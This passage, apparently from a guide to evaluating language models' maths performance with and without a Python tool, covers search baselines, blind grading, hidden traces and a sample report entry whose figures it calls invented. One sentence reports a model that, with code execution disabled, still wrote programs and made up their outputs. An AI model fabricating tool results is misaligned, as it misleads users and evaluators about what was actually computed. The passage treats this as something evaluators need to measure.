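The three conditions support a claim about scores: access to Python raises this model's accuracy on these problems. Stronger claims need further evidence.

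To support a claim that the gain comes from running code, an evaluator can add simulated execution, in which the model works through its program step by step instead of running it. Tong and colleagues used this condition to separate the effect of running a program from that of writing it. It is best to include plain Python as well as SymPy, because a model can't work through a call to SymPy's solve function this way.

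If a developer claims instead that a score with tools shows mathematical reasoning, the evaluator needs to know how much of each problem search alone can solve. Two people can rate how searchable each problem is from its statement and reference solution before seeing any results, and the report can give the tool gain separately for searchable and unsearchable problems. If time allows, a better and more direct test is to write the most obvious search program for each problem, using no idea beyond the statement, and run it under the same time limit as the model. When this program solves a problem, a correct answer from a model with Python is weak evidence of reasoning. A program that finds the right answer by testing cases up to an arbitrary limit should also count as solving the problem, since a model would get full credit for doing the same.

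Someone has to read the solutions before a report can make claims about their quality. The evaluator can draw a random sample of problems that the model solved both with and without the tool. The prompt should ask for a complete argument in both conditions. Graders should see the solutions in random order and without labels, although code in a solution will often reveal the condition. They also need a rule for when a search counts as a proof, for example if the solution shows that the search covered every case. With 40 pairs and no ties, the graders would have to prefer the same condition in at least 27 for p to fall below 0.05. A language model can grade more solutions than people can, but the evaluator must first check its judgments against human ones on part of the sample.

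### Cost, hidden traces and built-in tools

Testing 100 problems in three conditions, with eight attempts each, takes 2,400 attempts, plus any human grading. An evaluator with less money can run the required condition on a random half of the problems, or make fewer attempts per problem. The disclosure list costs almost nothing, so a small budget is no reason to omit it. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and argue that repeated runs should be required, not optional.

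Developers of closed models often hide the model's reasoning and sometimes the code it ran. An evaluator can recover the code, but not the hidden reasoning, by supplying the interpreter. The model then has to send its code to the evaluator's sandbox, which records every program, output and error. But people who use the product get the developer's built-in interpreter, and the model may work better with the one it trained on. It is best to run both. If the evaluator can run only the built-in one, the report should say which fields the developer does not reveal. *Evaluation Cards*, an EvalEval Coalition project that collects published evaluations, treats an absent field as a claim not made. Readers can sensibly treat a missing library list or call count the same way.

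A no-tool condition may not exist for some systems. A product may offer no way to turn off its interpreter, or may pass a question between several models. Deciding what counts as "the model" in such a system is partly a matter of choice. In the NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) define an AI model as its architecture and parameters only. They add that NIST has found no principled basis for including some attached components and leaving out others.

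If the evaluator can't disable code execution and can only ask the system not to use it, the resulting score measures performance under that instruction, and the report shouldn't call the difference between the two scores a tool gain. Even when the tool is disabled, the model may still write programs and invent their outputs, as one of Cheng and colleagues' models did. Counting these attempts shows how much of the apparent gain comes from disrupting the model's habit of using code. It also helps to include a second baseline, the closest version of the model that its developer trained to work in text, if one exists.

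### A model report entry

The entry below uses the 100-problem example, and the remaining figures are invented. Rows with three figures give results for no tool, tool optional and tool required.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version of 3 November 2026; developer's API; high effort; default sampling |
| Problems | 100 with short answers: 50 algebra, 30 geometry, 20 counting and number theory |
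| Attempts | One per problem in each condition; prompts and results for each problem published |
| Interpreter | Evaluator's sandbox; Python 3.13, SymPy 1.14 and NumPy; no network; variables persist; 15 calls of up to 30 seconds and 2 GB |
| Tokens | Limit 64,000, including tool output; average used 14,000 / 17,000 / 19,000; attempts that hit the limit 3 / 1 / 1 |
| Answer checker | SymPy equality, then a numerical test; unreadable answers 2 / 2 / 2, graded by hand |
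| Scores | 65 / 75 / 72 |
| Main comparison, chosen in advance | Optional minus none: +10 points (95% interval 1.5 to 18.5; exact McNemar p = 0.04); 15 gained, 5 lost |
| Exploratory comparison | Required minus none: +7 points (−2.7 to 16.7; p = 0.23 before correction); 16 gained, 9 lost |
| By subject, none to optional | Algebra 36 to 38 of 50; geometry 17 to 19 of 30; counting and number theory 12 to 18 of 20 |
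| Code use | Ran code on 62 problems when optional and 97 when required; 12% and 19% of runs crashed or timed out |
| Traces | Code and outputs complete; developer provides only a summary of the reasoning |
| Claim | Access to Python raises Model X's final-answer accuracy on problems like these |
| Not tested | Simulated execution, how far search alone solves the problems, quality of full solutions |
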